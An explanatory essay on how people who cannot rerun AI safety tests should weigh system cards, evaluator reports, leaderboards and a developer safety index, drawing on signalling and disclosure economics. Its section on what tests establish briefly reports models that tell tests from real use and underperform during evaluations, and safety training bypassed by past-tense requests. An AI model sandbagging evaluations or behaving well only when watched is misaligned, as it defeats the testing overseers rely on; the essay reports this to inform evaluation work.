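# How published AI evaluation results shape trust in developers among people who cannot check them

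## What is published about the safety of AI developers, and who has to rely on it?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually publish safety test results when they release a model. Government institutes, research groups and campaign organisations also publish assessments, some of the models and some of the companies. Readers include users, firms that buy access to the models, reporters, investors, and the officials who write and enforce rules for the industry. Very few of them could rerun the tests, because they lack the money, specialist staff or access. They therefore have to decide how much a published number should count in a company's favour.

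An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. The term "audit" is used more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures, which allows an organisation to audit itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for the leading AI developers, reserving the term for reviews by outsiders who have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

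### Four kinds of publication

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, results and safeguards. The people who write it know more about the model than anyone else, and their employer gains the most from a good result. Many cards also cite findings from outside testers.

Those outside testers, called third-party evaluators, are organisations other than the developer that test the system or review the developer's tests. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that examines leading models before and after release, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this work. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institute and its US counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Evaluators have less at stake than the developer, but they have usually also seen less, since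 most outside assessments rely on public information and public products.

Most leaderboards rank models by ability, so readers can learn little from a model's rank about how dangerous it is. The order can also mislead. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other, similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better, but a leaderboard will rank it higher.

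A safety index, such as the one from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compares developers using grades or scores. Its graders rely partly on documents that other people wrote, such as system cards.

### What a test can establish

Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon if someone pushed it to. In the AI Security Institute's automated tests, a second model marks the answers to a set of questions. In its agent tasks, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe the model by hand, and in human uplift studies researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days and the fullest studies several weeks. The institute warns against making strong claims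 based on the automated tests alone.

When a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound. They argue that no test can establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

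When testers fail to find a dangerous ability in a model, that is evidence that the model lacks it, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely they were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a model has the ability, and the test never credits a model with an ability it lacks. If the testers would find a real ability nine times in ten, their failure to find one should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If they would find it only three times in ten, the estimate should still be about 41%. The published sentence, "we did not find this capability", is the same in both cases, and an outsider can seldom judge how hard or how well the testers looked.

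Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough search for dangerous abilities could in principle be enough to guard against human misuse, since attackers can't use an ability they can't draw out. But testers would have to be reliably better than attackers at drawing out abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart think current testing falls well short of that. They also doubt that the argument applies to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities its testers never drew out. Models can also complicate the search. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed during evaluations.

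Tests of behaviour, unlike tests of capability, measure what a model tends to do. A typical one presents harmful requests and counts refusals. The count covers only the requests that the testers thought of, and researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A model can also behave well on a standard test and badly elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some testers also set traps in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. A harmful response reveals a fault, but a model that declines may either be well behaved or have recognised the trap. Tests of both capability and behaviour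 therefore give stronger evidence of a problem than of its absence.

Testing a model does not show how well the company guards it against theft, who can stop a release, or whether managers act on what their testers tell them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an evaluation of one component as if it covered the whole organisation. A model that the company uses only internally can also cause harm. Evidence about a company's practices comes from records, interviews and observed routines, and most of it is confidential. A published safety policy does not show whether the company follows it.

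### One result on its way to an official

Suppose an imaginary developer, Halden, tests its new model on 100 hacking tasks. Halden's policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves 15, and this one solves 12. Halden's testers know that they had four days and tried one software set-up, and that in nine of the failed tasks a tool crashed before the model had made any progress. They also know that 12 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%, which includes the 15% threshold.

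The system card reports only that the model solved 12% of the tasks, which is below the threshold, so readers do not learn about the crashed tool, the four days or the range. Halden has legitimate reasons for leaving out some of the detail. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold material that would guide attackers and test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into later models' training data, but the range is in neither category.

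Next, a grader at a safety index reads the card and credits Halden with testing for hacking ability and publishing a threshold. Combined with its other marks, this gives Halden a B. The index leaves out the 12, so a reader cannot tell whether Halden earned the credit for a reassuring result or for reporting any result at all. A newspaper then runs the headline "Halden among safest AI firms". Its readers don't see the separate category marks, the index's caveats, or the name and date of the model.

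A hospital purchasing manager who wants software to summarise patients' letters puts the grade in the file, but nothing there shows that nobody tested the model on patients' letters. That gap matters in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Finally, an official has to decide which developers need closer attention. The briefing note cites the system card, the index and the press, which all agree. Nobody has lied, but all three base their claims about hacking on the same four days of testing, and the official cannot see that either. Halden may also have changed the model since the tests, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

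### Why using the product does not reveal its safety

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. The standard example is a repair, since a driver whose car runs again knows the fault has gone but cannot tell whether the car needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

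An AI model is partly an experience good, because a programmer who uses it soon learns whether it writes working code. Its safety is a credence good, which customers can't readily judge even after using the model. They can learn little about a developer's care from a year without disaster, because the worst harms are rare and even a careless developer would very probably get through the year without one. The harm may also fall on people who aren't customers.

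*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how sellers can use this advantage to provide less than the customer needs, provide more, or charge for work they did not do. In AI safety, the likely counterparts are testing too little and overstating safeguards. Experts seem to treat people differently when those people can check their work. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

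Customers have some defences. A driver can ask the mechanic for the replaced part, which makes the work verifiable. A warranty makes the seller liable for a bad result. Doctors who do not sell drugs gain nothing by prescribing too many. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market keeps experts honest if a few conditions hold, one of which is that customers have either verifiability or liability. Buyers of AI cannot count on either. Bengio and colleagues describe developers' internal results as largely undisclosed, and the law on liability as unclear, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Third-party evaluators, who do not sell the AI they assess, are the closest equivalent to doctors who do not sell drugs.

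AI developers differ from the mechanic in the economic model, who knows what the customer needs. They cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance, even to themselves, that a system will avoid a particular harm. Complete candour from developers would therefore reduce the outsider's problem but not remove it.

### Trust in the model, the developer and the evaluator

Psychologists commonly describe trust as taking some risk based on a judgement of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews this work and adds a condition that philosophers stress, which is that the person who trusts cannot monitor the party they trust. Readers of a system card likewise cannot monitor the developer.

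*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, which belongs to a system in relation to a particular task, from trust, which belongs to the user. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, an idea that *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) traces to the researchers Lee and See. Too much trust leads people to over-rely on a system, and too little leads them to avoid a useful one. A user with a low-risk task can reasonably proceed on much less evidence. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the proper aim is "more trust in the trustworthy" rather than more trust in general, since the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust.

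Trust means something different for a model, its developer, and its evaluator. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) observes that benevolence and integrity fit awkwardly with software, so trust in a model is mostly an expectation that it will work reliably on a given task. Trust in a developer includes whether it will report an embarrassing result and pay for the safeguards it calls for. A trustworthy evaluator needs skill, access, and enough independence to publish bad results. A hospital might sensibly rely on a model to summarise letters while doubting that its developer would admit to a data theft, and a scrupulous company can release a model with a dangerous ability that its testers missed. Anyone who trusts a company because its model scored well is inferring that the evaluator is right about the model and that a good model indicates a trustworthy company, and the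 second inference is usually weaker.

### What each audience can check

Members of the public can try a model and see whether it refuses a request, but they cannot sample enough conversations to learn about rare failures. They may also think an outside audit guarantees more than it does, a problem Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". Journalists are no better able to repeat a test, but they can compare a document with a company's earlier promises, call an expert, and notice what is missing. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

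Corporate buyers can do more. A bank can write conditions into the contract and try a model on its own documents for a month. The trial gives it good evidence about the model's reliability on that work, but almost none about weapons-related abilities or the developer's security. Only the most technically sophisticated firms could examine those, and even they would need the developer to give them internal access. Investors may get confidential documents before they invest, but the safety claims in them are as hard for investors to interpret as public ones. Insurers need verified data that is comparable across companies before they can price the risk.

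Legislators rarely have to judge a single result. They can call witnesses, take expert advice and decide which results companies must produce, though major laws take years and the models change within months. Regulators may have legal power to demand documents that nobody else outside the company sees, and the AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators share sensitive findings with governments and oversight bodies under suitable controls. Some governments also employ their own testers. Where they do not, an official with the complete log of Halden's hacking test would still need someone who can tell whether the model failed because a tool crashed or because it lacked the ability.

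## Why would a published result tell an outsider anything?

Halden's 12% is useful to someone who cannot rerun the test only if a more dangerous model, or a more careless company, would probably have led to a different publication. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to employers and sellers. Their answers depend on what the sender must give up to send a message, whether the sender can lie, and what readers infer when the sender says nothing.

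### Signals that cost careless developers more

A signal is an observable act or result from which an outsider infers a quality they cannot see directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer could infer an applicant's ability from their education. He found that this works only if education is easier for abler people to acquire. If it is equally hard for everyone, applicants who face the same wage offer all choose the same amount of education, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

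Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less able workers 1 and the more able workers 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. The less able workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't enrol. The more able workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do, and the employer finds that the educated workers are the better ones. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. But if education cost the less able workers as little as it cost the others, everyone would enrol at 1.5 units and the employer couldn't use education to tell the two groups apart.

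An AI developer could signal that it is careful by inviting in an outside evaluator and letting them publish whatever they find. The invitation is riskier for a careless developer, which expects more embarrassing findings. A statement of safety principles is about equally easy for either developer to make, so it does little to help outsiders tell them apart. A benchmark score is somewhere in between, and it is weaker evidence if a developer can raise it by training on similar questions without making the model safer.

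Spence also notes that a signal can distinguish people by one ability but not by another. A rich company with hundreds of engineers may pass a demanding evaluation with little effort or expense, even if the company is careless. In that case, a pass is mainly evidence of its size and skill.

In Spence's job market, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and drop any belief that turns out wrong. Buyers of AI rarely get such a correction because safety is a credence good, so a mistaken idea about which results indicate care could last for years. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. The large AI developers release models repeatedly, so they have a reputation to lose, and this could make even a claim that is easy to make worth something. How much it is worth depends on how often outsiders catch false claims.

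A signal can be informative and still be wasteful. If Spence's two groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With the 1.5-unit education requirement, the less able get 1 and the more able keep 1.25 after paying for it, so both groups are worse off. An evaluation that only sorts developers would have the same drawback, but one that leads them to repair faults would not.

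### Claims that cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages, such as "We take safety seriously", that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Such messages can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a broad range within which the truth lies, and messages can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

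Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer would like readers to think its model is 10 points better than it is. The developer can credibly report whether the model is above or below 30, but not an exact score, because readers would subtract the exaggeration. Readers then assume 15 for a model in the low range and 65 for one in the high range. A developer at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. Developers below 30 do better with the low message, and those above 30 do better with the high one. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no message would be informative.

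Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the sender can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, and that messages are worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss. Both extremes occur in AI. A developer and its customer both suffer if a model deletes the customer's files, so a warning about that fault is believable even if it costs the developer nothing. A claim that the model is safe enough to buy lacks this credibility, because the developer gains from a better opinion of its model whatever the truth is, and a careless developer would make the same claim as a careful one.

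### What silence should mean

Published test results are usually more than cheap talk, since a developer that invents a number risks exposure by an employee or an outside tester. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, senders can withhold information but cannot lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981, and their argument implies that nearly everyone in it discloses, even without a law requiring it.

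Suppose developers' safety scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they rate it 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. The silent ones now lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. Once readers realise this, every developer above 25 wants to publish too. The average of those still silent falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. A reader who accepts the argument should treat a missing result as a bad one.

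The argument holds only if claims can be verified, disclosure puts little burden on the developer, and readers are sceptical when a developer says nothing. Readers must also know that the developer has a result to publish. AI evaluation meets none of these conditions fully.

Most readers cannot check a published result, and a few can partly check it. Government testers with access to a model can sometimes check a developer's number, and a developer that expects such a check has reason to be accurate. But an accurate number can still mislead, as Halden's does because of the crashed tool. The sellers that Grossman and Milgrom describe reveal quality itself, whereas a developer reveals the outcome of a procedure, and the reader has to know the procedure to infer quality from that outcome.

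Publishing also has drawbacks for a developer. Writing up a result takes staff time, and some details would help attackers or competitors. If these drawbacks are as bad as losing 10 points of reputation in the example above, unravelling stops at 20. A developer at 20 that stays silent is rated 10, the average of the silent group. If it publishes, it is rated 20 but loses the equivalent of 10 points, so it does no better. Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. That is a modest loss of information, but the drawbacks vary between real developers, and a careless company can always say that it withheld a result for security reasons.

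A developer may also be silent because it has not run the test. Suppose half of all developers have no result, for reasons unrelated to their safety, and readers cannot tell which half. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and look like one with no result. Rational readers will rate a silent company about 41 out of 100, so every developer that scored below 41 stays silent. This uncertainty probably matters more than the cost of publishing, because outsiders rarely have a list of the tests a company ran. Requiring developers to announce each test before running it would restore much of the pressure to publish, even if they could still choose whether to publish the result.

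Some omissions are even harder to notice. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' published safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Twelve developers had published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A reader who sees only the current version cannot be sceptical about a deleted promise. One innocent explanation the paper considers is that the people who write the list of changes record the ones they intended and overlook the rest. Where that happens, the omission is a result of poor record-keeping rather than an attempt to hide something, so readers who assume the worst will sometimes be unfair.

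### Readers who trust silence too much

Even where the other conditions hold, readers must also take a developer's silence as a sign of bad results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people make this kind of inference. In their laboratory game, one participant chose whether to disclose private information, and another then had to act without knowing whatever the first had withheld. The researchers also asked participants on both sides what they expected, to separate mistaken beliefs from careless play.

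Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. They withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence, and their expectations about receivers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests they misjudged what silence meant rather than failed to act on a correct judgement.

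Suppose that, in the earlier example, a third of readers assume a silent developer is average and rate it 50, while the other two-thirds work out the silent developers' true average. Every developer below 25 then gains by keeping quiet. These developers average 12.5, so the trusting readers overrate them by 37.5 points on average.

The finding about feedback is the most worrying one for AI. Participants in a laboratory can see after each round what a withheld result was, but people who buy AI software or read about it in a newspaper may never find out. But an abstract game also leaves out the cues people have outside the laboratory, such as a company's history or a journalist's remark that a report is missing. Experiments with certification labels come closer to the choices that AI users face.

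### What one pass is worth

How much a published pass should change a reader's mind depends on how often careful and careless developers would each publish one. Suppose 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones each run a safety test once on their model. If the careful developers' models pass 90% of the time and the careless developers' models pass 50% of the time, there will be 90 passes from careful developers and 50 from careless ones. Careful developers account for 90 of the 140 passes, so one pass should raise a reader's belief that a developer is careful from 50% to about 64%.

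Now suppose each developer can try up to five times and publishes only a pass. If the attempts are independent, almost every careful developer gets at least one pass, and so do about 97% of the careless ones. After seeing a published pass, a reader should put the chance that the developer is careful at about 51%, barely higher than before. The announcement is true and worded the same with or without retries, so a reader who doesn't know about them will still put the chance at 64%.

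Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where some developers tested several versions privately before publishing one.

If developers had to publish the results of all five attempts, the same tests would be very informative. Five passes out of five would raise the belief to about 95%, four would put it at 68%, and three would lower it to 19%. So the problem is the missing results rather than the number of attempts, and a reader who knows how many attempts there were can correct for much of it.

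The example overstates the damage from retrying because it treats attempts as independent. In practice, a model that fails a test will often fail it again for the same reason. If every retry gave the same outcome as the first attempt, the figure after a pass would still be 64%, so the right figure usually lies between 64% and the example's. A developer may also retry because it has repaired the fault, and then the later pass is real evidence about the new version.

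### Choosing the test

A developer that publishes every result can still influence readers through its choice of test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, a sender chooses an investigation in advance and must report the outcome to a receiver, who knows exactly how the investigation works and updates their beliefs correctly. Even so, the sender can often get more of the decisions it wants than it would with a perfect investigation or none.

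Suppose that 60 of every 100 models are safe, and that an official approves a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Without a test, the official approves none. With a perfect test, the official approves the 60 safe ones. Developers would prefer a softer test that passes all 60 safe models and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. Exactly 80% of the 75 models that pass are safe, so the official, reasoning correctly, approves them all.

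The official gains almost nothing from the softer test, because the developers set its difficulty so that a pass barely justifies approval. Halden could do the same, without anyone hiding or misreporting anything, by giving its testers four days when eight would expose more faults.

Unlike the official in the example, real officials do not know that 15 of 40 unsafe models would pass. If they think the test is stricter than it is, they will approve models that they would have rejected with full information. Disclosing all the results doesn't solve this. An official who can choose the test, or demand a harder one after seeing a pass, is in a much stronger position.

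### When does checking keep developers safe?

The arguments so far treat the developer's carefulness as fixed. A group of evolutionary game theorists has asked whether readers who check up on developers can make them more careful. In their models, each player in a large population follows a simple strategy and tends to copy strategies that earn more. The researchers work out which mixture of behaviour lasts.

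Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model users and developers who meet repeatedly. Developers build either a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which may bring a fine. Some users always adopt the product without checking, and some never adopt it. Others adopt it at first, check every round, and stop using it once they find it unsafe. Two other groups check less often. One checks only occasionally after several good rounds, and the other gives up on the product after several bad rounds but checks again from time to time. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, so they can observe it.

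In the main example, the user and the developer each gain 4 when the user adopts a safe product. The developer loses 0.5 by making the product safe, and the user loses 0.8 by adopting an unsafe one. Each pairing lasts ten rounds. The developer's average payoff per round is as follows:

| User's strategy | Safe product | Unsafe product, fine of 0.1 | Unsafe product, fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
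| Checks every round, stops if unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.3 |

When fines are small, a developer profits from selling an unsafe product to users who never check, but loses heavily if they do. Users have little reason to keep checking once developers behave well, though. Checking a safe product every round uses resources and reveals nothing new, so a user who does it earns less than a neighbour who never checks. Users who check only a quarter of the time after three good rounds cut their checking by more than half while keeping some pressure on developers.

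Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last. Users may refuse to adopt products that stay unsafe, if those products do net harm. They may widely adopt unsafe products, if the products are still of some use and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. Or they may widely adopt safe products, if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. In the third case nobody needs to check, because the fine alone keeps developers making safe products.

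Checking matters more in the simulations. Even with a fine of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, developers became safe when checks had a low cost. When a check cost 0.5, both populations went through cycles in which users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1, which is a quarter of what a user gains from a safe product, users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

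Bashir and colleagues also replaced copying with trial and error, using 100 simulated users and 100 simulated developers. Safe development persisted at higher checking costs than before because some users kept trying strategies that included checking, but it still failed when a check cost 2. When the learners experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers stayed safe even at that cost.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe development needs both affordable checks and meaningful penalties. Their results fit that advice, though the two partly substitute for each other. In their model, a large enough fine works without checks, and affordable checks can work with a small fine. But the model also has every developer pay the fine if users adopt its unsafe product. In practice, somebody has to detect the problem first, so the fine depends on checking too. A fine of 5 that a regulator imposes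 one time in ten deters no more than a fine of 0.5 imposed every time.

A bigger difficulty is that a check in this model always reveals whether the product is safe, while reading a system card does not. If careless developers can publish the same reassuring result as careful ones, users can check every round and still put no pressure on developers. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out unequal information, such as incidents that only some people see. Their case for easier checks therefore applies to published evaluations only as far as those evaluations distinguish safe products from unsafe ones.

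### Journalists and regulators in the models

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) deals with part of this problem by adding players who inform users. Its model has four populations: users, developers, regulators, and commentators such as journalists. Users either follow a commentator's recommendation or never adopt AI. Commentators can pay to investigate, which always reveals the truth, or guess for free. They gain reputation for being right and lose it for being wrong. Regulators decide whether to spend money on enforcement, and they earn more when users adopt AI.

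In the paper's model, when commentators investigate developers, a safe developer gets a payoff of 3.5 and an unsafe one gets nothing because users avoid it. When commentators guess and are wrong half the time, a safe developer gets 1.5 and an unsafe one gets 2 if regulators are lax. Safety becomes the better choice again only if regulators actively enforce the rules, which cuts the unsafe developer's payoff to 1.25. Good reporting can therefore replace regulation in this model, and regulators stop enforcing because they no longer gain anything from it.

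That arrangement depends on commentators continuing to investigate, which they do only if the reputational reward is large enough. Suppose every user follows their advice, guesses are wrong half the time, and a wrong recommendation lowers a commentator's payoff by 1. If investigating lowers the payoff by 0.5, any reputational reward makes it worthwhile. If investigating lowers it by 5, the reward must exceed 9, more than twice what a user gains from a safe product. Balabanova and colleagues found that when the reputational stakes were too low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Regulators may also have stopped enforcing by then, which would leave a system that relies on the press with little other protection.

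Reporting on the regulators has a different effect. If users adopt AI only where commentators find that regulators are doing their job, regulators must enforce the rules to get the benefits of adoption. Trust, safety and enforcement can then last together, unless enforcement costs more than regulators gain. Journalists also have an easier task, because they can more easily find out whether an agency inspects companies than whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But users then rely on the regulator's competence, and the model assumes that a regulator who pays for effective enforcement gets it.

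Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), from the same circle of researchers, ran versions of these games with language models as the players in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both since superseded, the roles of user, developer and regulator and told them the payoffs. In one version, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games, this made the GPT-4o players more trusting and compliant, but it had the opposite effect on the Mistral players, which mostly ended up as distrustful users, unsafe developers and lax regulators.

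Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the pattern again. GPT-4o players in the developer and regulator roles cooperated at first but did so less as the game went on, while cooperation among the Mistral players dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the stated payoffs and attitudes absorbed from their training data. They also warn that the choice of model greatly affects the results. These runs are therefore poor evidence of how people would respond to a regulator's reputation.

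All three papers treat each population as well mixed or as an average player, and none lets users choose between competing developers, which is the choice a published ranking is meant to support. The researchers also chose the payoffs rather than measuring them, so a checking cost of 0.5 or 1 doesn't correspond to any known number of hours or pounds. A regulator can use the models to identify what would help, such as lower checking costs or larger rewards for investigators, but not to work out how low the checking cost would have to be.

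## What does a safety grade or ranking measure?

Graders gave Halden, the imaginary developer, a B after reading its system card. Real developers get similar grades about twice a year. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

### How seven reviewers produce one grade

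The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators. These are specific practices or results, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models and how its model scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark. For the summer edition, the staff used company documents, research papers, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, and five returned it. They had chosen the companies partly by their place on the Arena leaderboard and partly to include North America, Europe and Asia.

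The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. Current Harms covers benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks covers each company's written policy for managing catastrophic risks. Existential Safety covers each company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers. Information Sharing covers disclosure and the company's stance on AI laws.

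Reviewers gave each company letter grades only in the domains within their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
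| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
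| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six domains count equally, so indicators in domains with fewer of them count for more. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so an Existential Safety indicator counts on average two and a half times as much as an Information Sharing indicator.

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute defends this as a way to use the reviewers' expertise, but admits that it makes grading less consistent. For example, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work in their comments only for Anthropic, although the institute describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as pursuing defence partnerships too.

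Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Five Cs average 2.0, and so do two As, a C and two Fs. Both sets would appear in the table as a C, even though the reviewers in the second set had no shared view of the company. The institute could reveal such disagreement by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

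### How easily a rank can change

Z.ai finished fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If five people graded a domain and one of them had given Z.ai a D instead of a D+, the domain average would fall by 0.06 to 0.08, because a step is usually worth 0.3 or 0.4 points. The overall score would fall by about 0.01, enough to erase Z.ai's lead. The step from D- to F is worth 0.7 points and would move the overall score by more than 0.02. Fs are common at the bottom of the table, so ranks there are especially sensitive to a single grader's mark.

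The larger gaps are more reliable. If every reviewer had graded Anthropic one step lower in every domain, its score would have fallen by about a third of a point, and it would still have been narrowly ahead of OpenAI. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is nearly twice as large. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that this panel, looking at this evidence, saw three leaders, followed by Meta and then the rest. This check would not reveal a mistake that all the reviewers shared.

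Converting scores to letters adds further distortion because the institute appears to round down. OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In summer 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C, so a drop of 0.03 points looks like a demotion. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute's staff also made mistakes in reporting the letters. They list OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table but a C+ in the text, and they write that no company exceeds a C- on Existential Safety, although the table has no grade above a D+.

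Changes in rank can mislead even more. One of the institute's key findings is that Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In the previous edition, xAI scored 1.17, Z.ai 1.12 and Meta 1.10, so only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta's score rose to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the scores of the companies just above it fell so much.

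Every returning company except Meta scored lower than before. Some may have become less careful, but the assessment also changed. Two of the eight earlier reviewers left and one joined. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. xAI, which had always returned the survey, did not return it this time.

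### Openness, safety and silence

The institute's main weakness is that its staff cannot verify what companies tell them. They say they "must assume official reports are truthful" and call this a significant limitation given the stakes. They also find it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Although spending on protecting models from theft matters a great deal, they left it out because companies rarely reveal it.

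Information Sharing makes up a sixth of the grade, but disclosure also matters in other domains. Reviewers judge a safety framework from its text. One indicator in Risk Assessment is how openly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and one in Governance is whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. A few indicators don't directly concern safety or disclosure. A company gets credit for returning the institute's own survey. It also gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, though a careful company could disagree with that call.

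A more detailed safety framework can apparently earn a better grade even when its central promise has become weaker. Anthropic's grade in the Safety Frameworks domain rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, and reviewers credited the detail of its definitions, thresholds and arrangements for outside review. Yet the institute lists among its main findings that Anthropic and three rivals had weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

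In Current Harms, the domain closest to outcomes, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- and Meta got a D-, a full point lower on the institute's scale. Meta still finished well ahead of them overall because it did better in every other domain except those that all three failed. The domains where it did better depend mostly on policies, procedures and disclosure.

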